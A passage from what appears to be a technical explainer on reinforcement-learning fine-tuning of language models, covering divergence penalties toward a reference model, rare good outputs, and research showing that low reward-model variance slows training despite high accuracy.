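In the cases so far, the penalty lets the fine-tuned model move too far from the reference model. But if good outputs are rare under the reference model, a penalty strong enough to be safe keeps the fine-tuned model too close to it to produce those outputs often.

Suppose the only good output has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of one in 10,000, and every other output has a reward of 0. If the generator returns the good output with probability p, the square root of the chi-squared divergence is about 100 × p. With epsilon = 0.1, the penalty is about 10 × p for a gain of p, so the reference model maximises the guaranteed minimum. Training becomes worthwhile only when epsilon is below the standard deviation of the reward on the reference model's outputs, which is 0.01 here. The error falls as one over the square root of the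 number of labels, so reaching that threshold would take about a hundred times as many labels.

A different penalty wouldn't fix this without more information about the error, because the lower bound by Huang, Block and colleagues also grows with √C\*. KL with beta = 0.1 would return the good output 69% of the time, but it would return a worthless output just as often if the reward model had scored it 1 by mistake. A developer who sees only scores and reference probabilities can't distinguish the two outputs. If the developer can generate some of these outputs, having people check a few is far cheaper than labelling a hundred times as many ordinary ones.

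Finding such outputs also takes many samples. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) cites a lower limit on the number of reference samples that any method needs to imitate a target distribution. In the example, returning the good output at least 90% of the time takes at least 9,000 samples per answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest estimating the available gain before training, but a developer who does this faces the same problem. A thousand reference samples would miss the good output 90% of the time, and the estimated gain would then be zero.

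A milder version of this failure occurred when He and colleagues trained an image generator to count objects. A strong KL penalty slowed its learning of this skill, which the reference model almost entirely lacked.

The best remedy is usually a better reference model. If supervised training on good examples raised the probability of the good output to one in ten, the bound on the shortfall, 2 × epsilon × √C\*, would fall from 20 to 0.63. The developer would then need to remeasure epsilon, because the old value was measured on the old model's outputs.

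Resetting the reference model during training can have a similar effect. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses resetting it in every round. For one variant of PPO and a simplified class of generators, it proves that training preserves coverage, so good outputs do not become too rare to find. Preserving coverage helps with the search for good outputs but does not make the reward model more accurate.

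### An accurate reward model that hardly separates outputs

Training can stall even when the reward model ranks every output correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to low reward variance, which is the variance of the learned scores over the outputs that the generator currently produces for a prompt. When these scores hardly differ, they provide almost no signal about which outputs to make more likely.

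Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the mean reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as variance^(−1/3), so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the learned one. They define accuracy as the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, regardless of the size of the gaps between scores. They construct a perfectly accurate reward model with which training is arbitrarily slow, and an almost entirely inaccurate one with which training is fast because it scores a single good output much higher than everything else.

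They tested this with Pythia-2.8B as the generator and a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They trained five proxies on pairs labelled by the gold model, varying the mix of pairs from the generator's own outputs and from an existing dataset, UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the gold model's scores without changing their order. All scores were on a common scale. The table shows three of the trained proxies, the sixth proxy and the gold model.

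| Reward model | reward variance | accuracy on the generator's outputs | accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the generator | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the generator | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the generator | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold order, smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with small gaps between its rewards raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of epochs, one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the generator's outputs. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few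 reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate but slow.

The advantage of a high-variance proxy was temporary. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In another experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised proxy reward the most for every generator, but it was inaccurate and did not raise gold reward the most.

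A developer could easily mistake low variance in the reward model's scores for a penalty that is too strong, and the penalty formulas handle it in opposite ways. In the three-output example, suppose the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the reward model scores the outputs 0, 0.01 and 0.02. At beta = 0.1, the optimal generator raises the mean true reward only from 1 to 1.07. After removing the mean error, epsilon is 0.81, so a penalty based on epsilon would prevent the generator from changing. The correlation between learned and true reward is 1, so the formula based on correlation sets the penalty to zero. The correlation formula is better here because multiplying the scores by 100 would make them exact.

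Rescaling does not help when the score gaps are small only among the outputs a competent generator produces. A reward model might score good prose far above gibberish but hardly distinguish one good answer from another. The overall spread of its scores is then large, but only because of gibberish that the generator never produces. Capping scores to protect against heavy tails can also cause this problem, since every output above the cap gets the same score.

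The remedy is to measure reward variance and the reward model's accuracy on the generator's own outputs before training. Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model can differ from one generator to another, so a public ranking of reward models cannot replace this check. If the variance is too low, training the reward model on pairs of the generator's own outputs may help. In their experiment, this raised the variance from 0.314 to 0.630 and improved accuracy on those outputs, but accuracy on UltraFeedback fell by 13 percentage points.
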